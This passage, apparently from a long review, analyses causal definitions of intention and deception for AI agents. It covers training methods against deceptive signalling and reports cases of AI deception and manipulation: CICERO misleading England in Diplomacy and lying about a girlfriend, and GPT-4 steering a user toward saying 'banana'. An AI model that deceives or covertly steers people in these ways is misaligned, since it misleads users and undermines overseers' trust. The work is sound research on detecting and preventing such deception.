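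Adding the collision to the model as a separate variable makes the problem worse. When the trip lowers Louis's utility by 5, guaranteeing the shot without the collision is not enough, so under the definition he intends the collision as a means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to exclude such cases. One requires the result to follow the agent's plan, and Louis's plan was to shoot. In a causal model, the death would have to come about along a particular path, so we would need the plan as an extra input. Another requires the agent's movements to be sensitive to circumstances. If the uncle had stepped aside, Louis would have aimed his gun differently, but he wouldn't have steered after him. To check this, we would need to model how Louis steers as well as his decision to set out. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks we should stop trying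 to rescue causal theories of action and start from the idea that an agent controls what it does.

Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, is less troubled by these examples. He thinks we understand actions through regular connections between means and ends, and that a model built to predict behaviour does better if it ignores freak cases. That is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't help us judge whether someone intended what happened on a particular occasion, which is often what an accusation of manipulation is about.

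### An adviser with two motives

The remaining problem is how to treat motives of unequal strength. Such questions can matter a great deal. For example, Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, considers how a counterfactual test might help to identify genocidal intent when a military action was also defensive. The examples below are simpler and were constructed for this report to test the definition.

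An adviser explains a product to a client. He comes to understand it, which is worth 6 to her, and she earns a commission, which is worth 3. Neither benefit depends on the other. The effort of explaining is worth −5 to her, so explaining is worth 6 + 3 − 5 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0.

If we guarantee that the client understands, doing nothing is worth 6, which is more than 4. If we guarantee only the commission, doing nothing is worth 3, which is less than 4. Understanding is therefore enough on its own, so the definition implies that she intends the client's understanding but not the commission, although she values both.

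This seems reasonable, because explaining would still be worth 1 without the commission but −2 without the understanding. When benefits add together, as they do here, guaranteeing a benefit gives the same result as removing it, as was done for Mary's asparagus. With both methods, the result depends on whether the other benefits outweigh the action's drawbacks.

Suppose someone tosses a coin unrelated to the client or the product. This creates two equally likely settings, and we can guarantee different things in each.

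| What we guarantee | Value of doing nothing | Enough to match 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 3 | no |
| Understanding | 6 | yes |
| Understanding on heads | ½ × 6 = 3 | no |
| Commission on tails | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | no |
| Understanding on heads and commission on tails | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | yes |

The package in the last row is enough, but neither of its parts is enough alone. To decide whether the adviser now intends the commission, we have to interpret Ward and colleagues' requirement that no proper subsets of the variables and their settings satisfy the inequality. We can read this requirement in two ways.

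On a "pruning" reading, we check only whether we could remove something from a package of guarantees. We can't remove anything from the package in the last row, so on this reading the adviser intentionally causes the commission when the coin lands tails.

On a "variables-first" reading, we first look for a minimal set of variables, guaranteeing each variable in every setting, and then remove settings. Understanding is enough, so the commission isn't in the set and the coin makes no difference. Ward and colleagues work in this order when they prove that if an agent intends to influence a variable, it intentionally causes one of that variable's outcomes. This is some evidence for the variables-first reading, but the proof only has to find one suitable set, so it doesn't rule out other sets.

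The pruning reading counts far too much as intended. Suppose the commission is worth only 0.01, so that explaining is worth 1.01, and a six-sided die replaces the coin. We guarantee understanding only when the die lands on one, and the commission on every roll. Doing nothing is then worth 6 × 1/6 + 0.01 = 1.01, which exactly matches the value of explaining, so we can't remove any guarantee. On this reading, the adviser intends even this tiny commission. With fine enough randomness, the same construction works for any benefit that an agent values and brings about, as long as the benefits are additive. Having a reason and acting for it would then be the same thing. The randomness is plausible because Ward and colleagues let modellers give an agent a private random seed for randomising its decisions.

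The variables-first reading can leave out outcomes that an agent intends. Suppose half of the adviser's clients learn from the explanation but buy nothing, which is worth 12 to her, and the other half learn nothing but buy the product, which is worth 8. She can tell the two groups apart but explains the product to everyone, which is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 − 5 = 5. Doing nothing would be worth 6 if the understanding were guaranteed, which is enough to replace explaining, but only 4 if the commissions were guaranteed. On this reading, then, she doesn't intend the commission even from clients who learn nothing. Adding a reference policy of explaining only to those who learn gives a better answer. That policy is worth 3.5, and guaranteeing the commissions raises it to 7.5, while guaranteeing understanding adds nothing. She therefore intends the commission from the clients who buy without learning.

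The variables-first reading is better, provided the reference set is rich enough. But it doesn't help with Louis, whose case involves only one variable. When his trip cost 20, we could remove the collision because the shooting settings were enough without it. Adding an irrelevant eight-sided die divides those settings into eight parts, each worth 10. Six of these parts and the collision, also worth 10, add up to exactly 70, so we can't remove any of them, and the death in the collision is intentional again.

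### Rival counterfactual accounts

Compagno objects to starting from an agent that maximises utility. He follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought we should find out why people act as they do before asking whether it is rational. In his formula, B is an intended effect of doing A if the agent would not have done A had they not wanted B. For instance, people light fires for heat if they light them when the room is cold and bright but not when it is already warm.

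Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, formalize this with two copies of a causal model that share the same outside factors. Nobody intervenes in the first copy, and in the second the agent sets a variable based on how its goal would have turned out in the first. For example, someone turns on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold. Weather and heating don't affect each other in the original model, but they become correlated once someone acts this way. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, a statistical test detected the correlation, which they treat as a sign that an agent is at work.

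To find out what an agent wants, they intervene on the effects of its action. If a smoker stops when we fix the amount of pleasure, but carries on when we fix the amount of lung damage, she smokes for pleasure. The method doesn't require utilities or a rational agent. The adviser would stop explaining if the client were sure to understand, but would carry on if the commission were guaranteed. By this test, she explains so that the client will understand, which agrees with the variables-first reading. Because the method fixes a variable throughout, an irrelevant coin toss can't change the result.

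It works less well for Larry, who goes to the shop if we fix either the haircut or the soda. Compagno and Zennaro accept that an agent may have several aims, but their formal definition has only one goal variable. Testing every combination of effects would show that Larry's two benefits matter together, though Compagno and Zennaro concede that this doesn't scale. It still wouldn't show whether the soda was only a backup reason.

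They no longer assume that the agent is an ideal maximiser, but they still assume that it knows the true causal structure, which rules out the mistake that meant the original Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally. They say that more complex cases would require dropping the assumption about knowledge, and point to Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), in *Intents in Actions*, on the agent's state of knowledge.

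One of their criticisms of earlier work is that a variable for intention, with arrows running back from effects to actions, creates a causal loop. They discuss Ward and colleagues' decision and utility variables as part of this criticism, but it does not apply there, because Ward and colleagues have no variable for intention and their graphs contain no loops by definition.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, do not use counterfactuals. They treat intention as a matter of degree and propose five measures of it, based on how an agent's actions relate to its surroundings and to its past actions. One measures resistance to distraction. Suppose a banknote on the pavement halves the probability that a commuter keeps walking, and she keeps walking anyway. The note contributes log₂(½) = −1, which counts as one bit of resistance. Another measures memory by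 how much information her past actions provide about her next one.

These measures might show that Larry is determined to get to the shop, but not whether he wants a haircut or a soda, because Pandžić and colleagues deliberately say little about the content of an agent's goals.

### Intention as commitment

Their interest in resistance and memory recalls an older idea, that an intention is a kind of commitment. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Michael Bratman, argued that desires don't settle what we will do. I may want clean teeth and believe I need a dentist to get them, but still not go until I intend to. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes how Bratman shifted attention from intentions while acting to intentions for the future, which commit us to a later action. His work led AI researchers to connect intention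 with planning and to build "belief-desire-intention" systems, in which intentions are separate from desires.

Ward and colleagues say that these frameworks usually treat intention as primitive and don't combine easily with statistical learning. They want to define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. The two approaches therefore don't compete directly.

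Commitment is also hard to recognise from outside. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) treats an intention as a set of states the agent has committed to reach, and counts maximising the probability of reaching them as evidence of intention. But when Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, he may also be maximising the probability that Alice's car burns. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds further scenarios to the comparison and withholds judgement when the agent had too little influence or its score is in the middle. This makes the evidence more reliable, but side effects that always accompany the goal would still look intended.

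Still, plans contain information about reasons that a single comparison of utilities leaves out. If Larry set out only for a haircut, he may look for another barber when Gus is too busy, and he goes home after his haircut if the soda has sold out. If he wanted both, he may try the shop next door for the soda. A policy can include these contingencies, but the definition uses the policy only to work out which outcomes result and how much utility to expect.

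## Deception as intended influence plus a false belief

Ward and three co-authors introduced the causal definition of deception in 2023, and Sahbane and colleagues restate it in three clauses. An agent deceives a target about a proposition if:

1. the agent intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
3. the agent does not believe the proposition.

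The first clause relies on the definition of intention in causal games. The other two need a definition of belief, which is harder to give because these games have no variables for what agents believe.

### Belief as behaviour

The solution is to define belief by what an agent does. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. A proposition here is any statement about the values of variables, such as "the user prefers drama".

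The helpful recommender, for example, shows drama to a drama fan, and would have shown her comedy if it had observed that she preferred comedy. It therefore believes she prefers drama. The addictive recommender observes the same preference but shows her addictive content either way, so its behaviour doesn't reveal any belief about her taste.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use the causal definition to decide which algorithms count as deceptive. They favor this account of belief because researchers can test it by changing what a system observes and watching what it does, without making claims about its mental states. They also report two results from the 2023 paper. An agent can't believe both a proposition and its negation, because it would have to act as though it had observed each one, and the two observations would lead it to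 act differently. And an agent has no false beliefs about anything it observes directly.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong nine times in ten, and it gets a payoff of 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for choosing the action that suits its strength. The signaller always defends, and the target attacks only those who retreat.

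The signaller has four possible policies. The last column below gives the expected utility of each if we guarantee that the target never attacks.

| Policy | Utility when strong | Utility when weak | Expected utility | With no attack guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend only when strong | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
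| Reversed: defend only when weak | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Always defending is better than the honest policy by 0.1. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would be better by 0.1, so the signaller intends to prevent an attack. A strong signaller defends under both policies and the target doesn't attack, so the guarantee changes nothing when the signaller is strong. Guaranteeing no attack only when the signaller is weak raises the honest policy's value to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0. The signaller therefore intentionally prevents an attack when it is weak, but this comparison doesn't show that intention when it is strong.

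To check the second clause, suppose the signaller is weak and defends. The target doesn't attack. It would have done the same if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. So it falsely believes the signaller is strong. Compared with facing an honest signaller, this mistake lowers the target's payoff by 1 whenever the signaller is weak, or by 0.1 on average.

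However, a signaller that always defends gives the target no information. The target thinks the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 both before and after it sees the defence, and it would not have attacked if it had seen nothing. Only a retreat would have corrected the target's mistake, so a weak signaller keeps the target in error by defending.

Whether this is deception depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The most common objection is that this leaves out causing someone to keep a false belief they would otherwise have lost. The causal definition covers such cases because its belief condition requires only that the target have a false belief.

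The third clause requires that the signaller not believe it is strong. The signaller satisfies this clause because it ignores its own strength when it acts. It observes whether it is strong or weak but defends either way, so on the behavioural definition it has no belief about its strength. Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller doesn't believe it is weak, which is presumably a slip for "strong", though both statements are true on their definition.

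### A betting game and two ways to prevent deception

In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, the signaller observes a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. It then tells the target a number, and the target bets on what the true number is. Both gain from a correct bet, but one time in ten the signaller gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2.

Suppose a correct bet is worth 1 to the signaller and the wrong bet is worth 2 on those special occasions. Always naming the true number earns 1. Naming the next number on the special occasions earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. If the wrong bet were guaranteed on those occasions, the honest policy would also earn 1.1, so the signaller intends the wrong bet. Trusting the signal is still the target's best policy, because the signaller tells the truth nine times in ten.

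If the true number is 0 on a special occasion, the signaller names 1. The target bets on 1, so it falsely believes that the number is 1. The signaller doesn't believe this, because it would have named 2 if it had observed a 1. The third clause holds here because the signaller responds to the true number, whereas in the war game it holds because the signaller acts the same way whatever the truth is.

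Sahbane and colleagues use the two games to compare ways of training an agent not to deceive. One method, path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training. In the war game, the signaller then can't affect whether the target attacks. It can only gain the 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, so it learns the honest policy.

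In the betting game, though, the signaller gets all its utility from the target's bet. Without the arrow, every policy is equally good, so the signaller has nothing to learn. Removing the arrow prevents deception by preventing all influence, including teaching, persuasion and coordination.

Their alternative, shielding, checks policies for deception. The algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe, finds the best available policy, and checks whether all three clauses hold in any one setting. If they do, it rejects the new policy. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference for later checks.

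Without safeguards, the trained signaller deceived the target in both games. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, while path removal produced it only in the war game.

Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, the target never changes its policy, and the best policies are simple enough to work out by hand. Checking every setting may be impossible in a realistic problem, and they don't know whether shielding reliably finds good policies.

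The check also depends on the proposition and the reference policy we give it. Always retreating in the war game is not deceptive, because it makes the target attack, which the signaller doesn't want. Suppose the shield uses this as its reference policy and tests for intention by guaranteeing only the target's decision, as Sahbane and colleagues do in their example. Always retreating would earn 2.1, still less than the 2.9 from always defending. The check would find no intention to prevent an attack, so it would approve the deceptive policy of always defending.

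### An intended decision or an intended belief

On the traditional definition, a deceiver intends the target to have a false belief. The causal definition requires only that the deceiver intend the target's decision. The two definitions differ little in the war game, because the weak signaller can prevent an attack only if the target believes it is strong.

An agent can intend to influence a target's decision without relying on the target's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of inadvertent deception in which Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Suppose she tells him because she wants him to come, and he comes only because of his mistake. Steffi intentionally causes his decision, Paul falsely believes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis, and Steffi doesn't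 believe it is. All three clauses of the causal definition hold, so it implies that she deceived him, even though she didn't know he had misunderstood.

The agent doesn't even need to have caused the false belief. Suppose a landlord learns that rents are rising and offers his tenant money to leave, so that he can charge someone else more. The tenant has read in a newspaper that rents are falling, and he takes the money because he expects to find somewhere cheaper. He would have stayed without the money, and he would also have stayed if he had known that rents were rising. The landlord knows nothing about the newspaper. He still satisfies all three clauses, because he intends the tenant to leave, the tenant has a false belief about rents, and the landlord doesn't share it.

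If the landlord knew what the tenant had read, some philosophers might accuse him of deception by omission. According to the encyclopedia, Chisholm and Feehan think we can deceive someone by letting them keep a false belief. But their view doesn't explain why a landlord who is unaware of the mistake should count as intending anything about it.

The causal definition also misses some deceptions. Suppose a woman falsely tells her dying father that his estranged son has forgiven him. She wants to comfort him, and he has no decisions left to make. This is clearly deception on the traditional definition. The causal definition misses it because there is no decision of his that she could intend to influence, and his behaviour may also give no evidence of a belief.

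Other recent definitions still require the deceiver to intend the false belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as producing an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on games between agents that model one another, defines a deceptive policy as one that "knowingly installs false belief", and treats a change in the victim's behaviour as a further effect that makes the deception useful. Both definitions exclude Steffi and the unaware landlord. They are harder to apply in a causal game, where we can guarantee a decision but have no variable for the belief behind it.

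The causal definition also doesn't restrict how the agent brings about the false belief. According to another objection the encyclopedia discusses, deception must work through evidence. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires and Ben is convinced by it, but not if he makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain. If Andrew's aim is to sell Ben garlic, the causal definition counts both cases as deception.

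### Uncertainty and ignorance

The second clause requires a false belief, and the behavioural definition attributes beliefs very freely. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying an umbrella lowers Clara's utility by 1, and getting wet would lower it by 10. She takes an umbrella because her expected loss without one is 0.3 × 10 = 3. She would also have taken it if she had observed that it was going to rain, and would have left it at home if she had observed that it wasn't. The definition therefore implies that she believes it will rain, although she thinks it probably won't.

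Suppose the weather forecaster also puts the chance of rain at 30%, but getting wet would lower her utility by only 2. She leaves her umbrella at home because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 is less than 1, though she would take it if she knew it was going to rain. On this definition, she believes it will stay dry. The two women assign the same probability to rain, but the definition implies that they have opposite beliefs because one of them minds getting wet more.

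This can make an honest speaker count as a deceiver. Suppose the forecaster announces the 30% chance of rain because she wants people like Clara to take umbrellas, and the day stays dry. She intends Clara's decision to take an umbrella, Clara "believes" it will rain, and the forecaster doesn't. All three clauses hold, although the forecaster told the truth and Clara understood her.

The same thing can happen whenever a target has only two options and would choose differently depending on whether a proposition is true. Its action will match one of those two choices, so it will count as believing either the proposition or its negation, however uncertain it is. Adding options helps only if some of them suit an agent that is unsure. In the betting game, a target that had heard nothing would still have to bet on one of the three numbers, and would count as believing that number was correct even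 though it had a one-in-three chance of being right. If it could decline to bet, its choice might reveal its uncertainty. Starace and colleagues say that the behavioural approach naturally distinguishes belief, disbelief and ignorance, but whether it does depends on which options the modeller includes.

Ignorance can look like a false belief for the same reason. Suppose a man wants the flat to himself, so he hides the newspaper to keep his flatmate from finding out about an earthquake where she is going on holiday. She leaves as planned. She would also have left if she had observed that there was no earthquake, and she would have stayed if she had observed that there was one. She therefore counts as believing that there was no earthquake, and he counts as deceiving her.

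Philosophers disagree about this kind of case. Chisholm and Feehan call preventing someone from acquiring a true belief "negative deception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the victim may simply be in the dark rather than mistaken. In the holiday case, we might reply that the flatmate assumes her destination is undamaged. Still, Starace and colleagues claim that the causal definition can distinguish deception from concealment and from unintentional misleading, and it doesn't do so for the hidden newspaper or Steffi's talk.

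### Speakers who would say the same thing anyway

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe that the target's belief is false. The third clause of the causal definition requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this change. Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe. If it is dangerous, he seems to have deceived her. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition allows for this case by requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true.

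But on the behavioural definition, an agent can lack a belief merely because it wouldn't act on it. Suppose a woman who runs a toll bridge inspected it last month and sincerely thinks it is safe, but a flood has since weakened it. She tells a traveller that it is safe because she wants the toll, which is worth 5 to her. Had she observed the damage, she would have said the same thing, because her guilt about lying would have reduced that gain by only 1. What she tells the traveller doesn't depend on whether the bridge is safe, so on the behavioural definition she doesn't believe that it is. She intends the traveller to cross, and he has a false belief, so the definition of deception implies that she deceived him.

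If the penalty for lying were 6 instead, she would have kept quiet had the bridge been damaged. She would then count as believing that the bridge is safe, and so not as a deceiver. Yet she says the same words in both cases and is just as sincere. She counts as a deceiver in the first case because she would have lied if the bridge had been damaged. That is a reason to distrust her, but it doesn't show that she deceived anyone this time.

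Under Starace and colleagues' version of the third clause, the bridge owner would not count as deceptive. They say that a deceptive algorithm "does not operate as though φ is true", where φ is the false proposition, and add that its behaviour would differ if φ were actually true. The bridge owner is sincerely mistaken and would say the same thing if the bridge were safe, so she doesn't meet this extra condition. Taken literally, though, the condition also excludes the standard example of deception, the weak signaller in the war game, because it would also have defended had it been strong. The signaller in the betting game still counts as deceptive because it names a different number when the truth is different.

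Their account of persuasion supports the opposite conclusion. They say that a persuader operates as though what it promotes is true and a deceiver doesn't, and that a developer who builds an algorithm to promote a claim without encoding it as true has made an explicit design choice. By this standard, a program that advertises every product as safe without any information about safety deceives people whenever a product is dangerous. Under the extra condition, the program doesn't deceive them, because it would write the same advertisement for a safe product.

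A better solution is to look at more of what the agent does. If the bridge owner walks across the bridge herself, and would take another route if it were damaged, her behaviour shows that she thinks it is safe. If the weak signaller sends for reinforcements, and wouldn't if it were strong, its behaviour shows that it believes it is weak. This doesn't require a new kind of model, because we can represent each combination of actions as a single decision. But the modeller has to include some action that depends on what the agent believes, and in both of Sahbane and colleagues' games the signaller can only send its signal.

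The third clause is so easy to satisfy that much depends on the first. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and not admit it. If it then does so, it looks deceptive. The second toss doesn't depend on the first, so the system doesn't believe that it made no trade, and the third clause holds. The user may well be misled, which satisfies the second clause. Only the first clause explains why the system isn't a deceiver, because the system doesn't choose its reports to affect the user. This would be true even if the coins were biased towards concealment.

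Starace and colleagues apply the first clause to the design of an algorithm, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This suits a game character that a programmer builds to mislead players. It is less clear how it applies to a trained system that learns to mislead people although nobody designed it to, and Starace and colleagues consider such systems a distinct problem. The designers might have chosen the architecture to make the system useful, while it misleads people because of what its training rewarded.

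### Definitions without intention

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid these questions by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition requires a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs, which we can explain by the system's having been optimised for something other than accuracy. The system doesn't need literal beliefs or goals, including the goal of producing false beliefs. They aim to identify risks, and they think a harmful pattern is equally worrying whether or not machines have minds.

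In clear cases, their definition and the causal one are likely to agree. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. The promise would have served no purpose if England had been going to leave itself exposed anyway.

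Another of CICERO's messages is harder to classify. After CICERO went offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues attribute this reply to its goal of gaining the other players' trust. But CICERO might have produced the reply only because it resembles what human players write. To apply the causal definition, we would need to know whether CICERO would still have sent the reply if the trust had been guaranteed.

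The definitions disagree about imitation. Language models sometimes repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because training rewarded the model for imitating text, an outcome other than the truth. Under the causal definition, the model deceives only if it gives the answer to bring about some decision by the reader. Shkolnikov points out that a model may favor a false continuation just because it learned it, not because it will mislead someone. He accepts that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did.

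Park and colleagues' definition handles the unaware landlord better, since he doesn't induce the tenant's belief. It has more trouble with a single lie, because it requires a pattern, and the woman at her father's deathbed may never have misled anyone before. A definition based on intention can be applied to one occasion, though we may have to learn a great deal about the agent first.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, offer a more formal definition without intention, based on the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief on receiving it and three conditions hold: the receiver's action actually or potentially benefits the sender, the action is a rational response to the belief, and the belief doesn't match the sender's own. The belief need not be false. Suppose a sender wrongly thinks a bridge is dangerous and persuades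 a traveller that it is safe in order to collect the toll. This definition counts the signal as deceptive, but the traditional one doesn't, because the traveller's belief is true.

Leaving out intention doesn't resolve the Steffi case either. If she gains from having Paul in the audience, the case meets Chen and colleagues' conditions: her announcement benefits her, his attendance is a rational response to what he believes, and his belief doesn't match hers. Their definition still requires attributing mental states to machines, since the third condition refers to what the sender believes.

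Chen and colleagues face the same difficulty with language models that make things up. A model might invent a reference that impresses a user, and they don't want to call this deception if the benefit was an accident. They therefore look for three further signs of strategy: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender increases, it recurs reliably in similar contexts, and it measurably affects the receiver's belief and action. The first is close to a test for intention. If a system stops inventing references once it no longer gains anything from them, that is evidence that it invented them for the gain.

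## Reading intentions off the behaviour of trained systems

We need an agent's utilities and its own causal model to work out what it subjectively intends, and we usually have neither for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a second definition that relies only on behaviour. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. If a recommender stops showing addictive content once its users are sure to watch, that suggests it was showing the content to make them watch.

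### From a change of policy to an intention

Behavioural intention treats an agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes any intervention on the causal model and returns the policy the agent would then follow. Let π be the policy it follows when we don't intervene. The agent behaviourally intends to cause an outcome in a setting if fixing that outcome in that setting is part of a minimal intervention that makes the agent abandon π. The intervention fixes a set of variables, each in its own set of settings, at the values they have under π, and it must be minimal in both the variables and the settings. This definition tests for a change of policy, where the subjective definition compares expected utilities. We also don't need to choose a reference policy, because the policy the agent switches to serves as the alternative.

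Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximises its expected utility under every intervention (robust optimality) and departs from its default policy only when doing so gives it strictly more utility.

The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing the results of π doesn't change π's expected utility, EU(π), since π produces those results anyway. The agent then compares EU(π) with the expected utility of an alternative π′ under the guarantee, and these are the two sides of the inequality in the subjective definition. A robustly optimal agent must switch to π′ if its expected utility is higher and keep π if it is lower. If the two are equal, an optimal agent may choose either, so Ward and colleagues need the second condition, which makes the agent return to its default.

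In the recommender example, the addictive policy already earns 1, the most any policy can earn, so a guarantee can at most make an alternative tie with it. Suppose the default is comedy for everyone, and we compare three systems that all show addictive content when we don't intervene.

| What we guarantee | Responsive system | Habitual system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | addictive | addictive | addictive |
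| Drama fans watch | comedy for everyone | addictive | addictive |
| The app keeps its blue background | addictive | addictive | helpful |

Every choice in the table earns 1, so all three systems are optimal. The responsive system counts as intending drama fans to watch. The habitual system keeps showing addictive content because doing so doesn't lower its utility, so it counts as not intending anyone to watch. Yet it has the same utility as the responsive system and treats real users the same way. The second condition excludes the habitual system from the theorem because it keeps departing from its default without gaining any utility.

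The erratic system counts as intending the background to be blue, which is absurd. Requiring a gain over the default, comedy for everyone, doesn't exclude this case, because the helpful and addictive policies both earn more. To exclude it, we would have to require that the original policy be strictly better than every alternative. But then the theorem wouldn't cover the responsive system either, because the helpful policy is as good as the addictive one.

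An experimenter can avoid ties by slightly penalising the suspect behaviour. Suppose the recommender can't observe the user's preference, and each addictive video lowers its utility by 0.1. Addictive content then yields 0.9, and comedy for everyone yields ½. If the experimenter guarantees that drama fans watch, comedy for everyone yields 1, so any optimal system switches to it.

It can also be unclear what counts as a change of policy. A thermostat stops heating when we warm the room, but it still follows the same policy of heating when the room is cold. A trained language model likewise has a fixed rule for turning prompts into responses. To apply their definition, Ward and colleagues treat the prompt as a description of the situation and the response as the policy the model adopts in it. They admit it is unclear how well these terms fit language models.

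### CoinRun and GPT-4

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In the standard levels, the agent starts on the left and the coin is at the far right. Di Langosco and colleagues took an agent trained on these levels and put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it. By their definition, this agent did intend to get the coin.

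The contrast is good evidence that the two agents had learned different goals. But moving the coin is more like moving the mouse's cheese than like guaranteeing an outcome, because with a guarantee the agent would get the coin whatever it did.

The negative result also doesn't rule out intention, since an agent that doesn't react to a guarantee may still have intended the outcome as one of several. Alice, who donates to charity for three reasons, would still donate if we guaranteed only one of the benefits. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own, and that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible. Ten outcomes already give 1,023 combinations, before we choose any settings.

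In one demonstration with GPT-4, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 gave the first answer to get the user to seek help.

In another example, the prompt gives GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asks what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. It agrees and stops hinting if the user suggests a banana, but keeps hinting if the user suggests an apple. Ward and colleagues also tell it that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then writes out a plan to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moves on to "banana" once that works.

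These were single exchanges with a model from 2023, without repeated trials. They illustrate the method but don't measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way. The banana game is the more informative example because the apple serves as a control and we know the goal in advance, so we can check that the test finds it. The aspirin example has no control, so we can't tell whether another reassuring sentence would have had the same effect.

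Ward and colleagues justify using the definition by arguing that GPT-4 is roughly a robustly optimal agent, since it adapts to prompts about programming, mathematics, translation and much else. This adaptability supports, at most, the first condition of their theorem. It gives no reason to think that GPT-4 drops a harmless habit that no longer serves a purpose.

### When a sentence does more than guarantee an outcome

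Ward and colleagues' last demonstration shows how the test can go wrong. A user asks GPT-4 to translate instructions for making something dangerous, and it does. When the user adds that they already know how to make it, GPT-4 refuses. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, the definition implies that it translated the text in order to give the user that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings of this. The first is that the definition gives the wrong answer, because GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the instructions were for, just as Louis didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. The added sentence corrected this by naming the product. The second is that GPT-4 knew what it was translating, but the sentence changed its goals. It put being helpful first until the user explicitly mentioned the danger, and then it put being harmless first. They think that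 on this second reading GPT-4 may have intended to instruct the user, so the definition gives the right answer.

But the second reading doesn't support the test. If the sentence changed GPT-4's goals, we can learn little from its new behaviour about the goals it had before. In a causal model, guaranteeing the user's knowledge would not change GPT-4's goals, but a sentence in a prompt can reveal a fact, change a goal or trigger a trained refusal. A simple control would be to name the product without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused this request too, the user's knowledge would not be the cause of its refusal.

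Experiments on other models show that adding a single sentence can change a model's action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose its next move on a grid. The experimenters interrupted its reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence. One version claimed that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second-choice move was correct. The analysis covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model would eventually have made. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. The sentence gave no new evidence and guaranteed no outcome, so we can infer nothing from these switches about what the model was trying to achieve.

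Language models' outputs are also partly random, so two responses can differ even if nothing relevant has changed. In a structural causal game, we could hold this randomness fixed as part of the setting, which treats the model as deterministic. Beckers (2025) argues against this in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He treats the model as nondeterministic and asks what it would or might have written in response to a different prompt. This is a reason to test for intention by collecting many responses to each prompt and comparing how often the behaviour occurs.

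### Concealing what the recipient already knows

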